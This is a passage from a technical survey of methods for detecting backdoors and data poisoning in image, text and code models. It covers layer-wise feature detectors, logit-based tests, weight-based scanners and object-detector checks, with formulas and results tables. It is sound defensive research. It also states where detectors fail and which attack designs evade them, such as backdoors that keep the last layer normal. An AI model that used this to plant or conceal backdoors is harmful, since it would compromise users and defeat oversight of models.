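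Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested detection methods on poisoning attacks that use no trigger. The poisoned samples paired ordinary descriptions of programming tasks with insecure code, and neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could reliably find them. Spectral signatures used features from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. The attacker hadn't changed the descriptions, so a poisoned sample had the same features as its clean version, and no method that used only those features could have told the two apart.

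## Experiments that follow inputs through the layers

The detectors for training sets mostly used features from a single layer near the end of the network. But a sticker changes the pixels, so a stickered stop sign already differs from clean speed-limit signs at the input, and later layers can't restore a difference that earlier ones have removed. The size of this difference relative to the ordinary variation among clean inputs changes from layer to layer. In the first layers, variation in lighting and background may hide it. In the last layers, neural collapse may move the stickered sign's features close to those of the speed-limit signs. The difference may therefore be clearest in a layer between these two extremes.

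### Where the gap peaks

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for this gap with six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and German road signs. At each layer, they averaged the features of some clean images from the target class. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely another image's features point in the same direction as that average:

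similarity = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

Here a is the image's feature vector and c is the class average. The result is 1 when a and c point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle, whatever the length of a. In the earlier two-feature example, the clean speed-limit sign at (4, 0) has a similarity of 1 to the speed-limit average, and the stickered stop sign at (−4, 10) has a similarity of −0.37 to the same average.

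In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class moved towards their class average first, and triggered images followed some layers later. So the gap between the two groups grew, peaked at what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer, and then shrank. The table shows how many triggered inputs a filter based on similarity to the class average found when it used only one of the ten layers in a CIFAR-10 model. Its false positive rate was about 2% or less at each of these layers.

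| Trigger | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint warping of the image | 0% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Different pattern for each image | 78.7% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% |

Layer 10 is the one that most earlier detectors would have used, and there the filter missed nearly everything.

A defender has no triggered inputs to find the critical layer with, so Jebreel and colleagues estimate it from clean ones. They find the layer where clean images' similarity to their class average rises most from the previous layer. The critical layer was nearly always this layer or one of the two before it. Their filter adds up an input's similarities at these three layers and flags the input if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average for its predicted class.

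On CIFAR-10, the filter had an average true positive rate of 98.1% and a false positive rate of 1.3%. On road signs, the rates were almost 100% and 5.9%, while activation clustering found only 25% of the triggered inputs and SCAn 46%. Much of the improvement came from the choice of layer. Against a small patch trigger on road signs, moving activation clustering to the new layer raised its true positive rate from 0.3% to 96.3%, and moving SCAn raised its rate from 46% to 86%. The new filter found only 1.3% of the triggered inputs when it used the usual layer.

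The false positive rates are higher than the 0.6% expected from a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations below the average if the similarities were normally distributed. One likely reason is that the defender computes both the class average and the typical similarity to it from the same clean images, which makes new clean images look less typical than they are. This would matter more on road signs, where the defender had about 29 clean images per class, than on CIFAR-10, where it had 100.

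Hou and colleagues also found that no single layer was best for every backdoor. They made t-SNE plots of 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images at several layers, with a poisoning rate of 10%. With a patch trigger, the poisoned images in all-to-all and untargeted backdoors formed groups in shallow and middle layers, though the all-to-all groups faded in deeper layers. An all-to-all backdoor with a warping trigger showed almost no separation at most layers. This last result is weak evidence that the features overlap, because a t-SNE plot can hide real differences. Hou and colleagues' detector found 95.8% of the poisoned images for that kind of backdoor.

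### Correlations between channels

Even at a good layer, a detector that compares averages can miss a difference in how features occur together. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which is a grid showing where in the image some pattern appears. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, built a detector called Beatrix that measures which channels are active in the same places. For channels i and j, it multiplies their activations at each position s and adds up the results:

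Gᵢⱼ = Σₛ vᵢ(s) vⱼ(s)

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is called a Gram matrix. Suppose two channels have four positions each, and a clean image gives (2, 0, 2, 0) in both. The matrix entry for this pair is 8. If a triggered image gives (2, 0, 2, 0) in one channel and (0, 2, 0, 2) in the other, each channel keeps the same average, but the entry falls to 0.

Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions, which raise every activation to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of the sum. These give more weight to strong, concentrated activations. For example, at order 1, a channel with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and one with (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a value of 16 when paired with themselves. At order 2, the first value is still 16, but the second falls to 8. In the experiments, detection stopped improving at about order 4.

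The detector then compares each entry with clean images of the predicted class. It takes the median of the clean values and their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median), and accepts any value within 10 deviations of the median. With a median of 100 and a deviation of 2, the accepted range is 80 to 120. A value of 150 is 30 above the top of that range, so its score is 30/120, or 0.25. The input's overall score is the average of the scores for all entries.

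Medians make sense here because a few odd images hardly affect them, and because Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of features did not follow the normal distribution that SCAn assumes. To set the threshold, they repeatedly held out some of the clean images and scored them against the rest, so that no image was scored against statistics computed from it.

With 30 clean images per class, Beatrix found 99.8% of triggered inputs on road signs and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 when every image had its own trigger. SCAn found 83% and 29%. Half of the test inputs were triggered, so Beatrix's reported precision implies false positive rates of about 0.2% and 5%. Beatrix could identify the target class from as few as eight clean images per class, and still worked when up to five of the 30 "clean" images were poisoned. It did less well on text and speech. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 90% and 75%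 of triggered inputs for two text backdoors, and 78% for one in speech recognition.

### Ranking neighbours at each layer

Distances from different layers are hard to combine because each layer has its own number of features and its own scale. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector called TED that uses ranks instead. At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean examples by their distance from the input, then records the rank of the nearest one from the class the model predicted for the input.

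Suppose the defender has 20 clean images each of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and the model labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit". In an early layer, the stickered sign's 14 nearest neighbours might all be stop signs, so the nearest speed-limit sign has rank 15. By the last layer, its nearest neighbour is a speed-limit sign. The stickered sign's ranks across four layers might be (15, 22, 9, 1), compared with (2, 1, 1, 1) for a clean speed-limit sign. TED uses PCA to learn what the rank sequences of clean inputs usually look like, and flags inputs whose sequences don't fit.

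Mo and colleagues tested TED on a difficult source-specific backdoor in which each image has its own trigger. With 1,000 clean images in total, TED found every triggered source-class input on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and road signs, while flagging about 5% of ordinary images, as intended. Beatrix found 82.5%, 90% and 100% of the triggered inputs on the three datasets, respectively.

Mo and colleagues also fault Beatrix for flagging 47% to 63% of another group of images on CIFAR-10 and road signs. These images carried a trigger but came from classes on which the backdoor doesn't work, so the model labelled them correctly. Flagging them is a mistake if the defender wants to stop wrong labels, but useful if the defender wants to discover that someone is using a trigger. Against an ordinary backdoor with a different trigger for each image, Beatrix found more triggered inputs than TED on CIFAR-10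 (99.0% compared with 91.6%) but raised more false alarms.

Ranks are less reliable when there are few clean examples. With two images in each of ten classes, the rank can only be between 1 and 19. A triggered input can also be far from every clean example and still get rank 1, because the rank records which example is nearest but not how near it is.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a limit on distance. It models the clean features of each class as lying within a tube at every layer. To set the tube's radius, TED++ takes the half of each class's clean examples that are nearest to the input and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these distances across all classes. If the input is further than this from the nearest clean example of its predicted class, it gets the worst possible rank, which equals the total number of clean examples.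 Otherwise it keeps its ordinary rank. A drawback is that a single loosely grouped class widens the tube for every class at that layer.

The ranks from all L layers form a sequence R = (R₁, …, R_L). PCA finds the main directions in which clean sequences vary, and TED++ rebuilds the new sequence from those directions alone. With the directions as the columns of a matrix U, the score is the squared error:

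e = ‖R − UUᵀR‖²

Suppose there are three layers, and clean sequences vary only by all ranks rising or falling together. The best reconstruction then replaces each rank with the average of the three. A clean sequence of (2, 2, 3) has a squared error of 0.67. With 50 clean examples, a triggered input that leaves the tube at the second layer might have the sequence (3, 50, 1) and a squared error of 1,538.

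The table gives the average AUROC over nine backdoors.

| Clean examples per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, road signs | TED++, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

In Le, Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC was below 0.7 for three of the nine backdoors with 50 clean examples (five per class), and its average fell below 0.7 only with 20. They overstate this weakness when they write that TED's AUROC is below 0.7 with fewer than 100 examples. TED also did better than TED++ on two of the nine backdoors with five examples per class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four backdoors with five examples per class, and TED averaged 0.693. IBD-PSC, which uses the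 model's outputs, beat TED++ on three of those four but failed on the source-specific one.

TED++ still works if some classes have no clean examples. For an input labelled with one of those classes, it uses the model's next most likely class that has examples. When 40% of the classes had no clean examples, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

Le, Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat the latent separability assumption. With five clean examples per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ detected these attacks with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.931. Le, Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qi and colleagues' finding is "not entirely accurate", because most layers separate triggered from clean inputs. But Qi and colleagues were asking whether poisoned samples form their own cluster in a training set, where the defender may have no trusted examples.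 An attack can prevent that cluster from forming and still leave triggered inputs looking unusual next to known clean ones. Nine backdoors are also too few to support the broader claim in *TED++* that any poisoned input inherently takes a different path through the network.

### Backdoors that are harder to learn

Several detectors of poisoned samples rely on the shortcut view, in which a backdoor is easier to learn than the main task. Hou and colleagues tested three predictions of this view on CIFAR-10, using a patch trigger and a warping trigger.

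If the backdoor is easier to learn, its attack success rate should rise early in training. The rate quickly approached 100% for all-to-one backdoors. For all-to-all and untargeted backdoors, it stayed below the accuracy on clean images during the first ten passes through the data, and was close to zero for untargeted ones.

A shortcut should also make the model rely on a small part of the image. Hou and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a prediction. For an all-to-one patch backdoor, the highlighted region was small and centred on the patch. For the other backdoors they examined, the highlighted region moved to the rest of the image and was larger than for the clean version.

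Finally, a model that relies on a strong trigger should stay confident on poisoned images despite changes to the pixels or the weights. This held for the all-to-one patch backdoor, but in the all-to-all and untargeted cases, confidence fell about as much for poisoned images as for clean ones.

These results aren't surprising, because an all-to-all backdoor still depends on the normal features, and no simple rule predicts the random labels of an untargeted backdoor. The shortcut explanation therefore applies only to backdoors in which the trigger alone largely determines the output.

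### Clustering a whole training set

Hou and colleagues designed FLARE to find poisoned training samples without relying on shortcuts or on any one layer. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and runs every training image through it. For each activation a, FLARE calculates how typical it is of its channel, using the average μ and variance σ² that the network stores for that channel:

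typicality = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

With σ = 1, an activation at the average scores 0.40 and one three standard deviations away scores 0.004. FLARE keeps only the lowest score in each channel, which belongs to the most unusual activation, whether high or low. It then joins these scores from every layer into one long list per image.

FLARE then uses UMAP to shorten the lists and a method called HDBSCAN to cluster them. HDBSCAN gradually raises the density that a group of points needs in order to count as a cluster, so loose clusters break up before tight ones. FLARE measures a cluster's stability as

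stability = λ_end − λ_start

where λ is the density level, equal to 1 divided by a distance between neighbours. A cluster that appears at a distance of 2 and splits at a distance of 0.5 lasts from λ = 0.5 to λ = 2, so its stability is 1.5.

Clean images from different classes form separate clusters in the last layers, and these could be mistaken for clusters of poisoned images. FLARE therefore removes layers one at a time from the end until the larger cluster is stable enough to suggest that the clean images have merged. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one, assuming that images with a shared trigger form the tighter group.

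Unlike activation clustering, FLARE compares all images at once, without using their labels. This should help detect all-to-all and untargeted backdoors, because poisoned images from every class can group by their trigger in the earlier layers.

The table gives the range of true positive rates for 22 backdoors on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Kind of backdoor | Number tested | Activation clustering | FLARE |
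|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 8 | 0% to 99.9% | 98.1% to 100% |
| All-to-all | 7 | 0% to 0.04% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Untargeted | 7 | 0% to 0.7% | 80.5% to 100% |

FLARE's false positive rate never exceeded 0.3%. Its lowest true positive rate, 80.5%, was for untargeted image warping, and the next lowest in that group was 97.9%. On ten backdoors in Tiny-ImageNet, FLARE detected 93.7% to 100% of the poisoned images.

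In Chen and colleagues' experiments with an all-to-all backdoor, activation clustering separated triggered from clean handwritten digits almost perfectly, but it found practically nothing in Hou and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Hou and colleagues used a much deeper network, ResNet-18. Their plots suggest that its last layers had merged the two groups.

Removing the flagged images and retraining cut the attack success rate of the all-to-all patch backdoor from 83% to 0.8%. One untargeted backdoor still appeared to succeed 64% of the time, but its trigger caused errors on 70% of images even in a model trained on clean data. The trigger seems to damage images enough to cause errors in any model, so the remaining errors don't mean that the backdoor survived.

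Hou and colleagues also tried five of the backdoors at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%, and FLARE still found nearly all the poisoned images. But 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, eight times as many as in the hardest SPECTRE tests. Much smaller groups of poisoned images may not form a stable cluster.

### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An extra token collects information about the whole image, and the model bases its prediction on that token. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) followed triggers through the 12 blocks of such models. At each layer, they subtracted the features of each clean image from those of its triggered copy and averaged the differences to get a single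 direction r.

They then tested whether this direction actually drives the backdoor. Across 33 models, adding r to all the tokens of clean images sent 94% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label in 54% of cases. They also removed the direction from the weights that write to the tokens, after scaling r to length 1:

W_new = W − rrᵀW

This cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a plot because they show that the shift affects the output. But they don't show that triggered inputs lie apart from clean images of the target class, since r compares each triggered image only with its own clean version.

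The layer at which the direction took effect depended on the trigger. For fixed patterns, adding r to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. This isn't surprising, because adding the average change near the input is almost the same as adding the trigger itself. Changing only the extra token had little effect until later layers, where the success rate rose sharply over two or three layers. This rise came in earlier layers for faint triggers spread across the image than for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a faint, spread-out trigger in each patch separately, but needs to combine positions to recognise a fixed pattern. The rise came at similar layers across datasets and poisoning rates, so a future detector might target particular layers for particular kinds of trigger.

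Calculating r requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore also tried a test that uses only the weights. For each class, it checks whether weights in the early layers line up unusually well with the direction the final layer uses to recognise that class. The test worked well for two faint triggers and was borderline for a third, but failed for patch triggers. The result also depended on how many layers the test covered and on its threshold, which a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack.

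### Clean data and false alarms

All of these methods need access to the model's internal features or weights, but their other requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Task | Data in the main experiments | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebreel and colleagues | Flag inputs at run time | About 29 to 100 clean images per class | Three, chosen from clean images |
| Beatrix | Flag inputs and find target classes | 30 clean images per class | One |
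| TED | Flag inputs at run time | 1,000 clean images in total | All convolutional layers |
| TED++ | Flag inputs at run time | Five clean images per class | All |
| FLARE | Clean a training set | The full training set, with no trusted images | All except some of the last |
| Backdoor directions | Study a known backdoor | Clean images and their triggered copies | Each in turn |

Testing more layers gives a detector more chances to find a trigger, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a defender tests 17 layers separately, with a false positive rate of 5% at each, and flags an input if any test does. If the tests were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58% of clean inputs would trigger an alarm. Neighbouring layers have similar features, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. To guarantee an overall rate of at most 5%, the defender would need a rate of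 about 0.3% at each layer, and several hundred clean examples to set a threshold that strict.

TED and TED++ avoid most of this problem by combining all layers into one score with one threshold. However, Mo and colleagues point out that a TED detector set to reject 5% of clean inputs will still reject about 5% of them when the model has no backdoor.

A small clean set also limits how low the false positive rate can go. If a defender with 50 clean examples sets the threshold at their highest score, a new clean input still has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding it. The real rate is probably higher for TED++, which uses the same examples to fit the PCA and to set the threshold. Five examples per class can therefore be enough to achieve a high AUROC but too few to set a threshold that reliably keeps false positives low.

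Choosing layers by looking at the results overstates the detection rate a defender could expect. In Jebreel and colleagues' test with image warping, the best single layer found 98% of triggered inputs, but the three layers a defender could choose using clean images found 91%.

FLARE selects its layers without information about which images are poisoned. In one test, this step reduced the false positive rate from 20% to zero, but it can select the wrong layers. The results also depend on the stability threshold. At the default of 0.02, FLARE flagged almost no clean images in tests of five backdoors. At 0.05, it flagged 34% of the clean images in one of those tests and 41% in another, and a defender who didn't know which images were poisoned might not notice the mistake.

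## Experiments on logits

Comparing features layer by layer requires access to a model's internals, which a company that offers its model only over the internet may not give. Logits, or at least probabilities, are often easier to get. A working trigger must also affect the logits, because it changes which class has the highest score, but the resulting logits needn't be unusual. In the earlier two-feature example, the stickered stop sign and a clean speed-limit sign both have a score of 4, although their features are far apart.

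Run-time detection depends on the claim that triggered inputs have unusual logits, or logits that react unusually when the input is disturbed. Judging a whole model depends on a different claim, that backdoored models produce unusual logits even on random noise or ordinary photographs.

### How stable is the prediction?

STRIP, a well-known run-time detector, blends a suspicious input with many clean images and records the model's probabilities for each blend. If someone blends a warning sign into a clean speed-limit sign, the model should become unsure. If a sticker alone determines the label, the model should keep answering "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture. STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy:

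H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes have an entropy of 1.49 bits, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits. STRIP flags an input if its average entropy is lower than normal for clean inputs.

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC apply the same idea in other ways. SCALE-UP multiplies the input's pixel values by several factors and counts how often the predicted label stays the same, so it works even for a defender who sees only labels. IBD-PSC instead scales up some of the model's weights, so the defender needs access to them.

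In the two-feature example, suppose that blending two images averaged their features. An equal blend with a clean stop sign at (−4, 0) would lower the scores of both the clean speed-limit sign and the stickered stop sign from 4 to 0. With the doubled trigger shift, the stickered sign's score starts at 12 and the blend still scores 4, so its label does not change. A stability test therefore works if the trigger pushes the score well beyond its normal level, or if the trigger withstands blending better than real objects do. A bright patch in a corner may well remain visible after blending, while two overlapping road signs obscure each other.

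Zhang and colleagues used STRIP to classify whole models as clean or backdoored, with a threshold meant to flag fewer than 5% of clean models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that STRIP flagged, not the share of triggered inputs it would catch.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Patch that works on one source class | 6.0% | 1.4% |
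| Different trigger for each image, one target class | 10.0% | 0% |
| Different trigger for each image, all-to-all | 2.0% | 0% |

The pattern fits the idea that the trigger has to dominate the model's prediction. In a source-specific backdoor, blending in another image also weakens the evidence for the source class, which the backdoor needs. An all-to-all backdoor also depends on the true class, and Hou and colleagues found that its predictions are about as unstable as those for clean images. Even a dominant trigger may not be enough for detection, since on ImageNette, a set of ten classes of larger photographs, STRIP flagged only 16% of models with the patch that worked on every class.

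Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that run-time methods often have difficulty distinguishing errors caused by a trigger from errors caused by the model's own uncertainty.

### The largest margin a class can reach

MM-BD, a detector from 2024, judges a whole model and needs no data. For each class t, it starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the logit margin as large as possible:

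largest margin = max over z of [gₜ(z) − max over k ≠ t of gₖ(z)]

Here gₖ(z) is the logit of class k for the input z, which needn't look like a real image. MM-BD then compares the classes' margins. If nine classes reach between 20 and 30 and the tenth reaches 80, it flags the tenth as the likely target. The reasoning is that the model overfits to the trigger, so the target's score can rise much further than that of an ordinary class.

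MM-BD uses the highest margin that *any* input can reach. A typical triggered input may have an ordinary margin even in a model that MM-BD flags correctly, so the result doesn't show whether a particular image contains the trigger.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives two reasons why tests like this fail. At a low poisoning rate, a backdoor can work well but leave too weak a signal for the target class to stand out. Some clean classes also have natural features strong enough to produce very large margins, which can cause a false alarm or hide the real target.

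The remedy, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), maximises the margin while keeping the features of z away from the natural features of the class. Little can then raise a clean class's score, but the trigger can still raise the target class's score. If each logit is a weighted sum of features and the feature vector must have length 1, the largest logit a class can reach is the length of its weight vector.

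| Class | Weight on its natural features | Weight on the sticker | Largest logit | Largest logit without natural features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warning | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Speed limit (target) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.8 |

Judged by the largest logit, "warning" looks the most suspicious. Without the natural features, only the target has anything left.

Yang and colleagues derive this result for linear classifiers, assuming that the weights of a clean class are a positive combination of its own training samples. They say this assumption holds for perceptrons and support vector machines. In the usual multi-class versions, however, the weights also include samples from other classes with a negative sign, so a clean class may keep some of its score.

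In a deep network, CSO uses about ten clean images per class to identify the features the class depends on. It then subtracts from the margin a penalty proportional to the cosine similarity between those features and the features of z. Yang and colleagues tested it on backdoors with the lowest poisoning rates that still worked. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10. For a backdoored model, a verdict counted as correct only if it also named the target class.

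| Models | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 86% | 96% |
| Patch, all-to-one | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Different trigger for each image, all-to-one | 5% | 76% | 84% |
| Patch, one source class | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard pattern, one source class | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
| Image warping, one source class | 5% | 0% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, five on each of ten models, so a single model can account for a difference of ten percentage points. The gains for the source-specific patch and chessboard are too large to come from one model. Image warping mostly went undetected. Against an attack designed to make the trigger resemble the target class, 90% to 100% of CSO's verdicts were correct.

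Maximising the target's logit alone, instead of its margin, usually worked less well. This makes sense because an input can raise every logit equally without making any class more likely. CSO also worked better with features from the last convolutional layer than from earlier ones. For the source-specific patch, 74% of verdicts were correct with the ninth convolutional layer and 96% with the last. Jebreel and colleagues found the clearest gap between triggered and clean inputs some layers before the end, but CSO doesn't measure that gap.

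### Learning from the logits of other models

A search over pixels is hard to adapt to text because words can't change by small amounts. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces TABDet, which tries a fixed list of phrases instead. Lyu later plotted TABDet's model summaries with t-SNE.

They give an example with the sentence "Today is really a good day". A clean model gave "positive" a logit of 3.68 and "negative" −5.23. A backdoored model with the trigger "really" gave "positive" −3.96 and "negative" 1.98, so the log-probability of "positive", the correct label, fell from about 0 to −5.94.

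A defender who doesn't know the full trigger may still be able to detect a backdoor using part of it. In tests of sentence classification, backdoored models were 97% accurate on clean sentences, 2% accurate with the full trigger, and 20% accurate with two words from a longer trigger. TABDet's 62,599 candidate phrases can therefore expose a backdoor without including the exact trigger. The detector inserts each phrase at the front and the rear of eight clean texts.

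Most phrases have no effect, so the summary of the resulting log-probabilities has to preserve rare values. If ten phrases gave a log-probability of −6 and all the others gave 0, the average would be only about −0.001. TABDet instead summarizes the log-probabilities by their values at selected ranks (quantiles), mostly near the extremes, and a small neural network classifies the models from these summaries.

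Lyu and colleagues trained this network on half of their 420 models and tested it on the other half. The AUROC on the test models was 0.98 for sentence classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for finding names. The best earlier detector in the comparison scored 0.87 on sentences and 0.72 on names. Replacing the quantiles with averages lowered TABDet's overall AUROC from 0.94 to 0.59. Keeping only the lowest value lowered it to 0.56, probably because some phrase will change the label even in a clean model.

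TABDet needs log-probabilities, a few clean texts, and many models that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored, but it doesn't need weights. It works only for triggers inserted as text, and Lyu and colleagues say that it can't handle triggers based on writing style. It also doesn't classify individual sentences as suspicious, because its classifier uses the whole distribution of responses.

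### Probing or reading the last layer

Two methods from May 2026 reduce the work much further. *HTell*, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, gives the final layers N random feature vectors and averages the resulting probabilities for each class i:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ,ᵢ

If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. The assumption is that training a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so more random vectors fall in it.

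For a network with a single linear last layer, a short calculation shows what this measures. HTell draws each feature evenly between 0 and 1 if the network's features are never negative, as in an ordinary ResNet. Each feature then averages 0.5, and the average logit of class i is

average zᵢ = bᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

With 512 features, if one class's weights are 0.01 higher on average than another's, its average logit is 2.56 higher, which makes it about 13 times as likely under softmax. HTell therefore largely measures each class's average weight and bias in such a network.

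Yu and colleagues read the weights directly. Their detector, *DFBScanner*, needs no inputs and doesn't run the model. They explain the signal with the training rule. For a poisoned sample with features h, each training step changes the target's weights and bias in proportion to

Δwₜ ∝ (1 − pₜ)h and Δbₜ ∝ (1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gives the target class. Early in training pₜ is small, so each poisoned sample adds nearly its full features to the target's weights.

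The trace this leaves varies by network. In some, the target class's average weight rose clearly, but in a ResNet-18 with a trigger blended across the image, the bias rose instead. An older detector that used only the average weight found 64% of backdoored models in one comparison. DFBScanner can use 62 measures, including the length of each class's weight vector and its similarity to the others. It compares the pattern across classes with the average pattern in known clean models.

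| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models in the main test | 4,850 | 4,320 |
| Clean models in the main test | 426 | 382 |
| True positive rate | 99.03% | 97.22% |
| False positive rate | 2.11% | 4.19% |
| Time per model | 13 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

DFBScanner's main false positive rate is lower, at 0.95%, but it comes from a smaller test, with two false alarms among 210 clean models. Most models in both benchmarks had a poisoning rate of 10%, far above the 0.1% in some of the CSO tests. In a smaller test at 1%, HTell still found 43 of 48 backdoored models.

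No single class stands out in an all-to-all backdoor, so a variant of HTell compares the whole profile of average probabilities with that of clean models. It detected 693 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. DFBScanner detected all 120 such backdoored models in its own test.

Attackers can also design backdoors that keep the last layer looking normal. Against such attacks, HTell's true positive rate fell to between 5% and 54%, but probing one block earlier raised it to between 69% and 92%. DFBScanner has the same weakness and, in the worst case, detected 2.5% of the backdoored models.

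### Making classes compete

BARBIE, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, measures how strongly one class's features can overrule another's. Take feature vectors v_b and v_k from classes b and k, and mix them. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that changes the model's label from b to k:

score(b → k) = smallest β for which the model labels (1 − β)v_b + βv_k as k

In the two-feature example, a clean speed-limit sign is classified as a stop sign once the share of clean stop-sign features passes 0.5. For the stickered stop sign with the doubled shift, the share has to pass 0.75. With the ordinary shift, the threshold is 0.5 again, because this example is linear and the result depends only on the scores. BARBIE usually splits the network near the middle, so the remaining layers aren't linear and the competition can provide more information than the original logits.

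In a preliminary test with real CIFAR-10 images, average scores for the classes of interest in a clean model were about 0.44 to 0.52. The target class scored 0.65 with an ordinary patch backdoor, but only 0.17 with a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image, presumably because features that suit one image don't dominate in others. BARBIE therefore also flags unusually low scores as suspicious, unlike stability tests such as STRIP.

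The finished detector, BARBIE, replaces real images with two constructed feature vectors for each class. One maximises the model's confidence in the class, and the other also lowers its confidence in the other classes, which should make the trigger's contribution clearer. BARBIE then checks whether the scores, and statistics such as their spread, fall within the range found in known clean models.

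On four small image datasets, BARBIE found between 84% and 100% of models with source-specific backdoors and nearly all of those with image-specific triggers. False positive rates were 0.3% to 3.7% after Zhang and colleagues widened the normal range to reduce them, and 16% to 22% without this step.

### Raw predictions in object detectors

An object detector, such as the one in a self-driving car, draws boxes around objects and labels each box. It first produces many candidate boxes, then removes overlapping duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents *DistScan*, which uses the candidates from before this step.

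DistScan runs the model on clean images, counts the candidates of each class and converts the counts to shares. A clean model's shares should be close to the class shares in its training data. DistScan measures the difference between the two sets of shares, P and R, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, R) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M), with M = (P + R)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which t-SNE also uses. Suppose the training data contain 50% cars, 30% people and 20% signs. If a model's candidates are 48% cars, 32% people and 20% signs, their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the training data is about 0.0004 bits. If the candidates are instead 35% cars, 25% people and 40% signs, the divergence is about 0.036 bits.

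Wang and colleagues tested 72 clean models and 216 with backdoors that made objects change class, disappear or appear from nowhere across a whole scene. The average accuracy was 97%, but they chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they tested. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. It averaged 0.87 on a further 360 models with other attacks and architectures.

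DistScan is sensitive to its settings. It ignores candidates with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising this limit to 0.001 cut accuracy from 95% to 68% for one type of detector on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. That type also needed cropped pictures of single objects, because whole scenes gave much worse results.

These results qualify the usual statement that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs. Its final boxes may be accurate even though its weaker candidates have shifted. Part of the shift may occur simply because an attack that relabels objects changes the class shares in the training data. The defender also has to trust the published shares, which may come from whoever supplied the model.

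### Known models and false alarms

Only the stability tests give a verdict on a single input.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it compares | Verdict on |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities and clean images | Entropy of blends with that of clean inputs | One input |
| SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | Labels before and after scaling the pixels | One input |
| IBD-PSC | The model's weights | Predictions before and after scaling weights | One input |
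| MM-BD | The full model | Classes of the same model | The model |
| MM-BD with CSO | The full model and ten clean images per class | Classes of the same model | The model |
| TABDet | Log-probabilities, clean texts and labelled models | Other clean and backdoored models | The model |
| HTell | The final layers and labelled models | Classes, with a threshold from other models | The model |
| DFBScanner | Last-layer weights and labelled models | Average pattern in clean models | The model |
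| BARBIE | The full model and known clean models | Normal range in clean models | The model |
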